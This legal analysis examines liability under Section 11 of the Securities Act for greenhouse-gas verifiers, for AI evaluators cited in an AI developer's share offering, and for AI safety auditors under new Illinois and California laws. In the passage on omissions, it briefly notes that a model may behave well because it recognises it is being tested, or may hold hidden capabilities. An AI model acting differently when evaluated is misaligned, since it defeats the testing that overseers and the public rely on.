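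The amount at stake is also hard to predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier makes $50,000 from a company that sells $300 million of shares. The shares fall 20 percent, or $60 million, in a bad year for the industry, and the emissions figures turn out to be wrong. If the verifier can prove that its error caused only $3 million of the fall, it breaks even if its chance of having to pay is 1.7 percent. If it can't prove this and owes the whole $60 million, the break-even chance is 0.08 percent. Emissions probably affect most share prices much less than profits do, so a court that apportioned the loss accurately would often charge the verifier little. But the verifier would have to pay economists and lawyers to prove its share of the loss.

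So the SEC's fear was plausible. But George May expressed a similar fear about accountants in 1933, and they continued to consent to the use of their opinions.

### Tuch's case for liable underwriters

Underwriters can still be liable when the verifier is exempt. If the emissions figures are in the registration statement and no expert is legally responsible for them, the underwriters have to investigate them. Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks this may be the better arrangement, at least for now.

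He doesn't deny that Section 11 would make verifiers more careful, but he objects that underwriters can largely stop checking when an expert signs, and the verifier may not be a good substitute for them. Verifiers don't need a licence, their skill varies widely, and it's unclear how well they follow the standards they choose. They also have less money and less of a reputation to lose than underwriters do.

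A verifier worth only $2 million can't lose $60 million, so with the same $50,000 profit its break-even chance would be 2.5 percent. It could sensibly accept a job that a rich accounting firm would refuse. Its consent would then relieve the underwriters, who could have paid investors, of most of the checking, and leave investors with a claim against a firm that couldn't pay it.

Underwriters, by contrast, are well placed to make others do the checking. They aren't committed to an offering until they sign the underwriting agreement, usually on the eve of the sale, so they can threaten to withdraw. They already use this power to obtain letters from the company's lawyers and auditors. Tuch thinks they could deal with emissions figures by hiring an outside verifier, employing one, or demanding a letter from the verifier the company has already paid. He expects them to prefer the letter because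 it costs them almost nothing.

That letter could bring back some of the liability that the SEC had removed, because an underwriter that has to pay investors may be able to sue the author of a careless letter for negligence. The verifier could at least negotiate the letter's wording, which it couldn't do with investors' rights under Section 11. But a verifier frightened enough to refuse consent might also refuse to write the letter, or might disclaim responsibility for the document's accuracy, as law firms commonly do in their letters. A court would probably give a letter with that disclaimer little weight, and the underwriter would have to hire or employ a verifier after all.

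Tuch accepts that accountants should be liable for audited accounts, actuaries for insurance reserves and engineers for mineral reserves, because their standards are much more settled than those of greenhouse-gas verifiers. His argument should therefore weaken as verifiers agree on how to do the work.

### What an underwriter can check

Few bankers know whether 0.4 or 0.5 is the right emission factor for a particular power grid, which weakens this argument. Tuch himself expects courts to demand about as much care from underwriters as from verifiers. An underwriter that lacks the expertise would have to buy it, most likely from the same engineering and consulting firms that companies use, which work to the same unsettled standards. If the first verifier can't judge the figure reliably, a second one hired by the bank won't be able to either.

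Some mistakes take less environmental knowledge to find. The rule let a company include different businesses in its emissions figures than in its accounts, as long as it explained any material difference. Suppose a metals company left out a half-owned smelter. The underwriters' lawyers, who would have read the accounts and the joint-venture contract, might notice the omission before a verifier who had been sent a spreadsheet. A bank that handles several offerings in one industry might also notice that a company's emissions looked unusually low compared with its competitors'.

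An underwriter can also choose the verifier, and can insist on reasonable assurance when the company wanted to pay for less. So making underwriters liable would probably give investors better-chosen verifiers and somebody with the money to pay a claim. It would do much less about errors the whole profession makes. Underwriters might also not try very hard, because in Strauss's study of public offerings they paid settlements as rarely as auditors did.

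### A verifier with little at stake

One argument for making verifiers liable is that a verifier that visits a plant and reads the meters is better placed to find a mistake than a bank that reads the verifier's letter. If the verifier faces only claims for fraud, it can be careless with little legal risk, and the company it is checking pays its fee. Evidence on auditors gives some support to the idea that liability would help. Venkataraman and colleagues found that accounts were more conservative before a public offering, when Section 11 applied to the audit, than afterwards.

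The history of auditing raises doubts about the argument that a profession should settle its standards before accepting liability. Tuch quotes Thomas Bourveau and colleagues, who see a "striking resemblance" between today's checking of environmental and social reports and company auditing in the early 20th century. Congress imposed liability on accountants before auditing had matured, and James Hall expected this to make them check far more than they had. If he was right, liability can help to create standards, and an exemption may delay them. However, accountants had an advantage because companies needed an audit to sell shares and would pay for the extra work.

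The SEC's dividing line also encourages weaker assurance. An expert can escape liability by diluting its opinion, and here the rule itself provides a way to do this. A verifier worried about lawsuits would prefer to give only limited assurance. If a company volunteered for the stronger, reasonable level and filed the report, the verifier would face the liability that limited assurance avoids. Underwriters would prefer a report at the reasonable level, since it would lighten their own burden.

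Verifiers may have needed the exemption less than they thought. After *Omnicare*, it is hard to sue over a sincere opinion, and even harder to sue over a statement that the verifier found no problems, which is the kind the SEC exempted. Such a statement is false only if the verifier did find a problem, though it could also mislead if the verifier skipped work that any reader would assume it had done. The exemption would still have saved verifiers the cost of defending such suits, which may be most of what they feared.

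Section 11 reduces the underwriters' duty whenever an expert signs, so making verifiers liable would partly replace the underwriters' care with the verifiers'. This makes the choice between the two groups sharper than it has to be. Only Congress could change the rule, but without it, making verifiers liable would add their care to that of the underwriters.

### The rule's suspension and proposed repeal

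The SEC adopted the rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. Legal challenges followed almost immediately, and a notice the SEC published that April, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2024), delayed the effective date indefinitely. In March 2025, under a new administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court. Several states had joined the case to defend it, and in April the court paused the proceedings at their request.

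The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw the climate rules entirely, including the change to Rule 436 that would have protected verifiers. The SEC now argues that it had no authority to adopt the rules, and that they were unnecessary, strayed from the concerns of securities law, cost companies more than the information was worth, and discouraged them from going public. None of these main grounds concerns whether verifiers would accept liability, so the proposal doesn't show that the SEC has changed its mind on that question.

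The SEC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 3 June 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. Withdrawing the rule requires a further vote, and the rule stays suspended until then. The 2024 provisions never entered the Code of Federal Regulations, so repealing them would not change its text. The proposal does not affect Rule 436(c), the exemption for quarterly reviews.

### Verifiers at work without Section 11

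Many American companies already hire verifiers voluntarily. Tuch cites figures for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Of the companies in the index that had their environmental and social reports checked in 2023, 77 percent used engineering firms and small consultancies. By another count, accounting firms did only 19 percent of this work in 2020.

Section 11 doesn't apply to most of these reports, because companies publish them outside their registration statements. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the accounting firms, which have the most to lose, were avoiding liability. Engineers' experience of measuring emissions, or their lower fees, would explain the figures at least as well. Limited assurance is also the most common level in voluntary climate reporting. Since Section 11 seldom applied, companies probably chose limited assurance because it is cheaper and their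 data weren't ready for anything stronger.

The European Union's 2022 sustainability reporting directive requires large and listed companies to obtain assurance for their sustainability reports, and California requires many companies that do business there to obtain it for their emissions. A verifier's report under either law creates no Section 11 liability unless the company uses it in a U.S. registration statement and the verifier consents. A plentiful supply of willing verifiers in Europe would therefore not test the SEC's prediction, and local liability rules would complicate any comparison.

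A company that needs the same emissions figures checked for California and for a sale of shares would provide a better test. Tuch notes that companies may put such figures into a registration statement without an SEC mandate, partly to avoid seeming to hide them from American investors. If verifiers signed reports at the reasonable level for California but refused consent to filing them with the SEC, Section 11 would be the most likely reason. If they consented for a higher fee, the SEC's exemption would look unnecessary.

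## An AI evaluator's report in a share offering: would Section 11 apply?

AI evaluators may soon have to decide whether to consent, a decision greenhouse-gas verifiers never faced. AI evaluators are outside organizations that test an AI developer's models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or check the developer's safety claims. They can publish their findings on their own websites, where Section 11 doesn't apply. But AI developers have begun selling shares to the public, and a developer might want to include an independent evaluator's favorable finding in its registration statement.

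### Anthropic's offering and its evaluators

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion.

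OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft that the public can't see. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* reports that OpenAI isn't planning an IPO before 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company delayed the IPO to address safety concerns (Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*). SpaceX, which also develops AI models, went public in June 2026.

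Anthropic's filing contains many warnings about safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* counts over 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", which might force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Outlook India adds that AI-assisted research could improve models faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures for them. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company downplays the danger to sound like a normal business.

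An evaluator's name is useful to a developer that wants to reassure investors, but a developer doesn't need an expert to support its warnings. Anthropic also offers reassurance, describing strict guardrails and restricted-access programs that it designed to block misuse.

Anthropic has evaluators it could cite. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Six of its employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic may redact material such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

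On 5 November, between the filing and the sale, METR published two reports from an earlier project at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

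For Section 11 to apply to METR's reports, Anthropic would have had to bring a finding from them into the registration statement. Their release during the offering didn't make them part of it. A company can bring a report in by accident, because the SEC has long treated a live link inside a prospectus as making the linked page part of the prospectus. If Anthropic quoted an evaluator as an expert, it had to file the evaluator's consent publicly as Exhibit 23. Mowshowitz reads the filing as keeping Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but a company can describe that commitment without relying on the evaluators' findings.

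### A profession without a licence

Section 7 requires consent only from someone whose profession "gives authority" to a statement, and an evaluator could argue that it has no such profession. AI evaluators don't need a licence and, unlike the qualified persons in mining, have no professional organization that can expel them.

This argument would probably fail if the developer had used the evaluator's name to reassure investors. Greenhouse-gas verifiers don't need a licence either, and the SEC was ready to require their consents when they gave reasonable assurance. SEC staff also require consents from banks that write fairness opinions, although the Act doesn't mention bankers. In both cases the company presents the opinion of someone who is supposed to know more than it does, or at least to be more objective. The Act does mention engineers, and many evaluators are engineers in any ordinary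 sense of the word.

Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators need to be independent of the company and to have expertise in assessing the most advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. An investor's lawyer would quote that to show that an evaluator's statement carries authority.

Like the banks, an evaluator could state in its consent that it doesn't admit to being an expert. This would do no harm and might help a little, since no court seems to have decided whether an AI evaluator is one. But an evaluator that dislikes the risk would do much better to refuse consent. A developer that quoted its report without consent would break the SEC's rules, and the evaluator would not be liable under Section 11.

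Section 7 requires consent for the use of a report written for another purpose, but it exempts a "public official document or statement." A developer might therefore be able to cite a published test by a government evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, without its consent, and investors would then have no expert to sue.

### Quoting a finding or adopting it

Whether an evaluator has to consent can depend on a few words. The sentences below are invented, as is Corran, the evaluator.

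| Wording in the registration statement | Does Corran have to consent? |
|---|---|
| "Corran tested our latest model and found no evidence of dangerous cyber capability." | Yes |
| "We include the safety information in this section on the authority of Corran, which reviewed it." | Yes |
| "Corran has access to our systems and publishes its own assessments." | Probably not |
| "We believe that our latest model has no dangerous cyber capability. In reaching this view we considered an outside evaluator's work." | No |

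The third sentence describes an arrangement and doesn't pass on an opinion. If the developer added that Corran's assessments had been favorable, it would be summarizing them and would need Corran's consent.

The last sentence follows the wording that SEC staff allow for appraisers. SEC rules require a mining company to include an engineer's report, but no rule requires a developer to include an evaluator's. A developer can therefore normally adopt the finding as its own and leave the evaluator out. Investors may not lose much information if the evaluator publishes its report anyway. They can read METR's report on METR's website, as buyers of Ford Motor Credit's bonds could look up a rating that the prospectus left out.

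The underwriters would prefer the first two sentences because they would then have much less to check. Anthropic had more than twenty underwriters, and probably few of them knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They could instead ask the evaluator for a private letter, as Tuch suggested for emissions, but the evaluator might refuse that too.

A developer that adopts a finding also has to be careful not to adopt only the reassuring part. METR judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might have crossed the early-warning threshold. If a developer stated the low risk as its own opinion and left out the possible crossing, investors could argue that the omission had misled them. The evaluator would not be liable for this under Section 11 unless it had consented, and even then it could defend itself by proving that the developer hadn't fairly represented its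 statement.

### When "we found no evidence" is false

Suppose that Corran consents to the use of the first sentence in the table, and six months later criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The share price falls and investors sue. The attack shows that the model was dangerous, but Corran's sentence was about what Corran had found. *Omnicare* protects a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong, but it leaves investors three grounds for a claim.

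They could show that Corran didn't believe what it wrote. If two of its testers had watched the model break into a simulated hospital network, and their manager had dropped the result to keep the client happy, the sentence would be a lie. It would also be false, though not dishonest, if one team had reported the result and the person writing the summary had missed it. "We found no evidence" is partly a statement of fact about the evaluator's own records, and *Omnicare* protects statements of fact less than opinions.

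A supporting detail could be false. Corran might have added that it ran 200 tests on the model the developer was about to release, with the safeguards switched off. If the developer had given Corran an earlier version by mistake, that detail would be false even though everyone at Corran believed it. Corran would have to prove it had reasonable ground for that belief, perhaps by showing that it had checked the version number.

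Omission is the most promising argument for investors, because a reader of that short sentence would assume much about the tests behind it. Corran may have had only four days for testing. The developer may have refused to turn off the safeguards, so Corran saw the model decline to help but never learned what it could do. Or the model may have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this last possibility among the limits of its own assessment, along with stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes its models have, so an evaluator could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

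The remedy is to disclose the review's limits, as METR already does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, states at the top that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that the review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Investors who had read that would struggle to argue that they expected a thorough independent test. But the caveats protect METR only if they appear with the conclusion. An evaluator deciding whether to consent should therefore insist that the developer print them next to it, even if they make the conclusion less useful for selling shares.

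Redactions are harder to deal with. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative for its conclusions about AI-driven research, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is about as open as an evaluator can be in the circumstances. But suppose an evaluator knows a redacted fact that makes its published conclusion misleading. Its agreement with the developer prevents it from disclosing the fact, while Section 11 makes it liable for leaving the fact out. Its only safe course is to change the conclusion or refuse consent. (The redactions also protect evaluators in practice, because investors can't easily describe an omission they have never seen.)

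Greater access has a similar drawback. Investors would get a better opinion, but the evaluator's files would also contain more that they could use against the evaluator. *Omnicare* requires an opinion to fit what the speaker knows, and an evaluator working in the developer's office knows much more than one given a login for a week.

Timing could also cause trouble, because an expert must have reasonable ground for belief on the effective date. METR's review concerned models from July, and Anthropic's registration statement took effect in November. A new model released in between could make a sentence about "Anthropic's models" false, but not one about "the models of 15 July". An evaluator should therefore either date its finding or keep testing until the sale.

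The finding most likely to matter to investors may be about the pace of progress rather than safety. METR believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled in a year, with much of the increase due to AI itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR studies this because faster progress makes the risks arrive sooner. To an investor, faster progress is good news about the product, and Mowshowitz considers AI that improves AI to be the core of Anthropic's business plan. An evaluator could therefore be sued for overestimating a company's progress. METR disclosed disagreement and uncertainty among its staff, which would help it in court.

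### What counts as a reasonable investigation

If investors prove that the statement was false or misleading, the evaluator can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably. An auditor can point to its profession's standards, but AI evaluators have no settled standards. They disagree about how many attempts to give a model, how much to train it for the test, and what to infer when it fails. A judge or jury would have to choose between the two sides' experts, probably after a disaster that made the original testing look inadequate.

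The evaluator's own record would probably matter most. An evaluator that accepts the developer's description of its safeguards makes the same mistake as the auditors in *BarChris*, who took management's answers on trust. It should test the safeguards or state plainly that it didn't. It should also confirm which version of the model it has, try seriously to make the model show what it can do, and read the transcripts of tests that seem odd. A competent evaluator can do all of this, but it takes time and computing power, and the developer controls access.

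A refusal of access needn't ruin the defence. If the developer withholds the training data, the evaluator can report that it didn't see them and narrow its conclusion. Giving the broad conclusion anyway would put the defence at risk, because a prudent person doesn't vouch for something he wasn't allowed to examine. Auditors have long been able to qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client blocks an important part of the audit. This gives them power over the client, which needs a clean opinion to sell shares. An AI evaluator has less power, because the developer can sell shares without its report.

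METR's two kinds of work for Anthropic involved very different amounts of investigation. For the October review, it read one internal report. For the assessment it published in November, it analyzed internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. A court would more readily accept the November work as a reasonable basis for a broad conclusion, while the October work could support only a narrow one, such as whether the company's argument is coherent. The new arrangement for embedded evaluators is closer to the November work.

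### Buyers and bystanders

Neither the hospitals in the example nor their patients could sue Corran under Section 11, because it compensates only buyers of registered securities, and only for a fall in the price. People harmed by the model would need some other claim, such as negligence, and the registration statement would matter to that claim only as evidence. Section 11 also gives an evaluator no reason to worry about a danger that wouldn't affect the share price. For example, a model that slowly made its users worse at thinking for themselves might still be very profitable.

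Some investors also fall outside Section 11. The Business Times reports that Anthropic was raising a further $26 billion through a private placement, about $10 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. Those buyers would have no claim under Section 11 even if they had relied on an evaluator's report.

People who buy on the stock exchange after the offering have to trace their shares to the registration statement. This is fairly easy at first, because existing shareholders usually can't sell yet and nearly all the shares in the market come from the offering. It gets much harder once they can sell. Business Today puts Anthropic's value at $1.41 trillion, counting all shares at $78 each, which implies about 18 billion shares. The 980 million in the offering are about 5 percent of those. Someone who bought after the rest became tradable would rarely be able to prove that his shares came from the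 offering.

### After the offering

A listed company files an annual report with the SEC. The report is not itself a registration statement, so a developer could quote an evaluator in it without creating Section 11 liability. But companies that have been listed for a while can usually register new shares on a short form, which incorporates the latest annual report by reference instead of repeating it. The form for employee share plans does the same, and a newly listed company often files one almost immediately.

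An evaluator quoted in an annual report may therefore be asked for consent even when the company has no plans to raise money. If it agrees, its words become part of the registration statement, and employees who get shares under the plan may be able to sue over them. A short-form registration can stay open for years, and the SEC treats each new annual report as starting a new registration statement for liability purposes. An evaluator that consents every year is therefore exposed to liability each time, and it should check whether the new report still includes last year's statement about last year's model. The same applies to technology companies that have been listed for decades and now develop AI.

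In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for predictions, which excludes IPOs but can protect evaluators in later offerings. It covers an outside reviewer's report to the extent that the report assesses the company's own predictions. Congress was mainly thinking of financial forecasts and management's plans, though, so the safe harbor would not protect a statement about what a model can do today.

If the evaluator publishes only on its own website, investors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5. The rule can apply to statements on a website, and once Anthropic's shares are trading, a METR report could easily move the price. But an investor would have to prove intent or recklessness. An evaluator that hid a dangerous result would risk liability, but one that chose a poor test and honestly reported the outcome would not. The Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011)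 that the person who "makes" a statement is the one with ultimate authority over it, so METR is responsible for its own report and Anthropic for what it writes about the report.

A careless evaluator might also face a negligence claim, but courts have long been reluctant to let strangers sue over careless words, which would protect it in most states. METR publishes for anyone to read, so its audience is close to the indeterminate class that worried Cardozo.

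### Ten cents a share

Anthropic's offering gives a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose that an evaluator had consented to a statement in the registration statement, that the statement was false, and that the shares had fallen 10 percent, from $83 to $74.70, when investors sued. If the original buyers still held all 980 million shares, damages would be $8.30 × 980 million, or about $8.1 billion. (The underwriters also had an option on another 147 million shares, which would raise the figure by 15 percent if they used all of it.)

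Suppose also that the evaluator made a profit of $2 million on the work. Under the earlier break-even formula, it could accept at most a 0.025 percent chance, or about one in 4,000, of having to pay the full amount. But it is unlikely to have to pay that much. The table adds more realistic assumptions, all invented, one at a time.

| Assumption | Evaluator pays | Break-even chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
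| The evaluator owes the whole fall | $8.1 billion | 0.025 percent |
| It proves that its error caused only a tenth of the fall | $813 million | 0.25 percent |
| Also, holders of only a quarter of the shares can sue and do | $203 million | 1 percent |
| Also, other defendants pay nine-tenths | $20 million | 10 percent |

The last row depends on the other defendants being able to pay. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the full $8.1 billion sixteen times over, so investors would have little reason to pursue a small evaluator. But he also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If demand for AI collapsed, its share price would fall and it could quickly run out of money. The evaluator might then have to try to prove that its mistake had little to do with the loss, without a solvent issuer as co-defendant.

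Unlike the hypothetical evaluator with a $2 million profit, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, Scripps News reports, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. With no fee, the break-even chance is zero in every row. A fall of much less than 10 percent would also ruin an organization of this kind. If a nonprofit evaluator had $100 million, which is an invented and probably generous figure, an error that cost investors about ten cents a share, or roughly an eighth of 1 percent of the price they paid, would use up all of it.

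A small firm can sometimes disregard a liability that it could never pay, as the greenhouse-gas verifier with $2 million might have. METR has less reason to take that risk, because consenting would bring it no extra income. It already has access to Anthropic and can publish its findings. Like the rating agencies after July 2010, it can refuse consent and carry on as before, so refusing is the sensible choice. Investors would then lose a legal claim against a nonprofit that couldn't pay them much.

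A commercial evaluator might decide differently. A large consulting firm could charge for the risk, buy insurance and spread the cost over many clients, as the big mining consultancies can. Its consent would be worth more to investors and underwriters because it could pay a meaningful part of a judgment. It would also want more clients in the industry, which gives it a stronger motive to keep developers happy than a nonprofit funded by donations has.

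## AI safety audits required or encouraged by law: who bears the liability

In an AI safety audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims or practices. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has begun to regulate who may do such audits, and a bill in Congress would make them compulsory nationwide. METR can refuse to let a developer quote it to investors and still evaluate models, but somebody will have to sign the audit reports that Illinois requires. Most of these reports need not be included or cited in a registration statement, so the auditor's liability will depend mainly on the audit laws themselves and on the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

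### What Illinois asks an auditor to sign

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, with support from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of them must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. (A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property.)

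The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. It doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe. A developer that fully follows a mediocre safety plan can get a good report, which limits what the auditor can get wrong. Suppose the plan commits the developer to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor's statement that the developer complied may be true even if the test was poor, but it may be false if the developer skipped the test for one model and the auditor didn't notice.

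According to CNHI, a representative of TechNet, an industry association, told a committee in May 2026 that by requiring the audits, Illinois would be making private actors reach "highly subjective determinations". That subjectivity might reassure an auditor worried about lawsuits, because a sincere judgment is hard to prove false.

The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit", and the report must list everyone who worked on it. The developer must publish a copy on its website within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but the names will usually be visible. Accounting firms name their audit partners on a separate form, but Illinois has given AI auditors no similar alternative.

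The Illinois Act's penalties apply only to developers. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have an audit done. The Act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it preserves people's existing rights under other laws. A careless auditor therefore faces the same liability in Illinois as it would without the Act.

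Almost anyone with the right staff can carry out these audits. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" and audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no licence. While the bill was in committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he could see nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, and legislators then tightened the wording. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, still complained in The Korea Times that the law "describes a profession that does not exist." Like a greenhouse-gas verifier, an auditor can't be sure how much checking a court would consider enough.

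### Registered and credentialed auditors in California

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. From 2029, AB 1405, the compulsory one, will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence, must not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff, and must give clients a signed statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. The state can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these duties, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

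SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and misrepresentations in an audit report.

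Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The summary gives two dates for opening the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December seems more likely, because the summary's list of deadlines sets separate dates for the two tasks. The order also gave the state until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor on tougher measures. These include IVOs inside developers' offices, IVO verification of developers' risk assessments, and a "kill switch" that the government would check.

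The signed statement that AB 1405 requires is a liability risk for auditors because it concerns their own work, which makes it closer to a statement of fact than the rest of the report. Investors sued BDO over a similar sentence in its report on AmTrust.

California auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Plaintiffs can search these records, but a careful auditor can also use them to show what it did. Illinois lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid it to copy or keep documents. Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor sued five years later might be unable to prove that it had checked anything. An auditor would be wise to require the developer, by contract, to preserve the documents.

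### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on advanced AI. It describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to which the internal team and the outside reviewer report. The accord is voluntary. The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

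An auditor that works only under the accord probably faces the least risk of liability to third parties who rely on its report, because few of them will see it. The developer may still announce that it passed the audit, so the auditor should control how the developer describes the audit, as banks do with their fairness opinions.

| Measure | What it asks of the auditor | What it can do to a careless auditor |
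|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual report on whether the developer complied with the Act | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, independence and a signed statement about the audit | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | Proof of expertise, if the auditor wants the credential | Suspension or loss of the credential |
| White House accord | A check on whether the developer's controls work | Nothing |

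Losing a registration or a credential could put an auditor out of business, but it wouldn't compensate anyone hurt by a bad audit.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would ask auditors for a much bolder opinion than Illinois does. An independent organization would have to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. (OpenAI supports that requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.) An Illinois auditor says the developer did what it promised, while a federal auditor would say the promises were good enough. That judgment would make the opinion more useful to the public, but victims and newspapers would also point to it if a disaster followed.

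The two systems could eventually merge, because Illinois can let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's.

### An audit as evidence

SB 813 is the only one of these measures that specifies the legal weight of an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

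Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a city's water pumps, and residents who fall ill sue the developer for negligence. The developer shows the jury a favorable audit. The jurors can treat the audit as a sign that the developer took care, but they can still decide that it was careless. The audit may also help the residents, particularly if it recommended a safeguard that the developer never installed. The summary on Mondaq says that an audit may give developers some protection, which is fair if they expect a favorable result.

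This rule does little to help the auditor. An auditor doesn't develop, modify or use the model in the ordinary sense, so the rule wouldn't apply if the residents sued the auditor directly. The auditor could tell the jury that it had followed recognized standards, but professionals could do that already. SB 813 also states that it doesn't establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", and that provision isn't limited to developers. An auditor that skipped a step therefore wouldn't automatically owe damages, although the residents could cite the omission as evidence of carelessness.

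The rule may make lawsuits more of a nuisance for auditors. If a developer relies on the audit in court, the residents' lawyers will want the working papers and will question the auditor's staff under oath about every shortcut. The auditor bears some of that cost even if nobody sues it, and in Laux and Newman's model such frictions make auditors turn away sound clients. But developers should be willing to pay more for an audit that may help persuade a jury.

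### Who could sue the auditor

The developer can sue the auditor for breach of contract if the auditor does poor work or leaks confidential information. Auditors have a lot of control over this risk because they negotiate the contract. Professional firms commonly cap what they can owe a client, often at the fee or a small multiple of it. If the cap were $500,000 and the auditor's mistake cost the developer $50 million in lost business, the auditor would pay 1 percent of the loss. The Illinois Act doesn't forbid such caps, but they don't bind anyone who didn't sign the contract.

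Businesses that rely on a report, such as an insurer that covers the developer or a bank that lets the model handle payments, may also lose money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which concerned the auditor of the failed computer maker Osborne Computer, California's Supreme Court was reluctant to let such third parties sue, as the court in *Ultramares* had been. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, though people whom the report was specifically intended to influence can sue for negligent misrepresentation. One of its reasons was that auditors facing wider liability might do less work in young industries where many companies fail.

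An Illinois statute protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people who aren't their clients. An AI testing laboratory without an accounting licence wouldn't qualify. If the statute covers AI safety audits, the same careless report could cost a laboratory more than it would an accounting firm.

Compulsory audits give plaintiffs a new argument, however. Under section 552 of the *Restatement*, someone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor "shall produce a report", which the developer must publish. An investor might therefore claim to be one of the intended readers. I think a court would probably reject this claim, because the Act is about catastrophes and expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity from the damage it counts.

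The investor would have a stronger case if the developer had sent him the report and the auditor knew about it. The Mondaq summary advises investors to ask about AI audits before they buy a company, so it could become common for developers to send them these reports.

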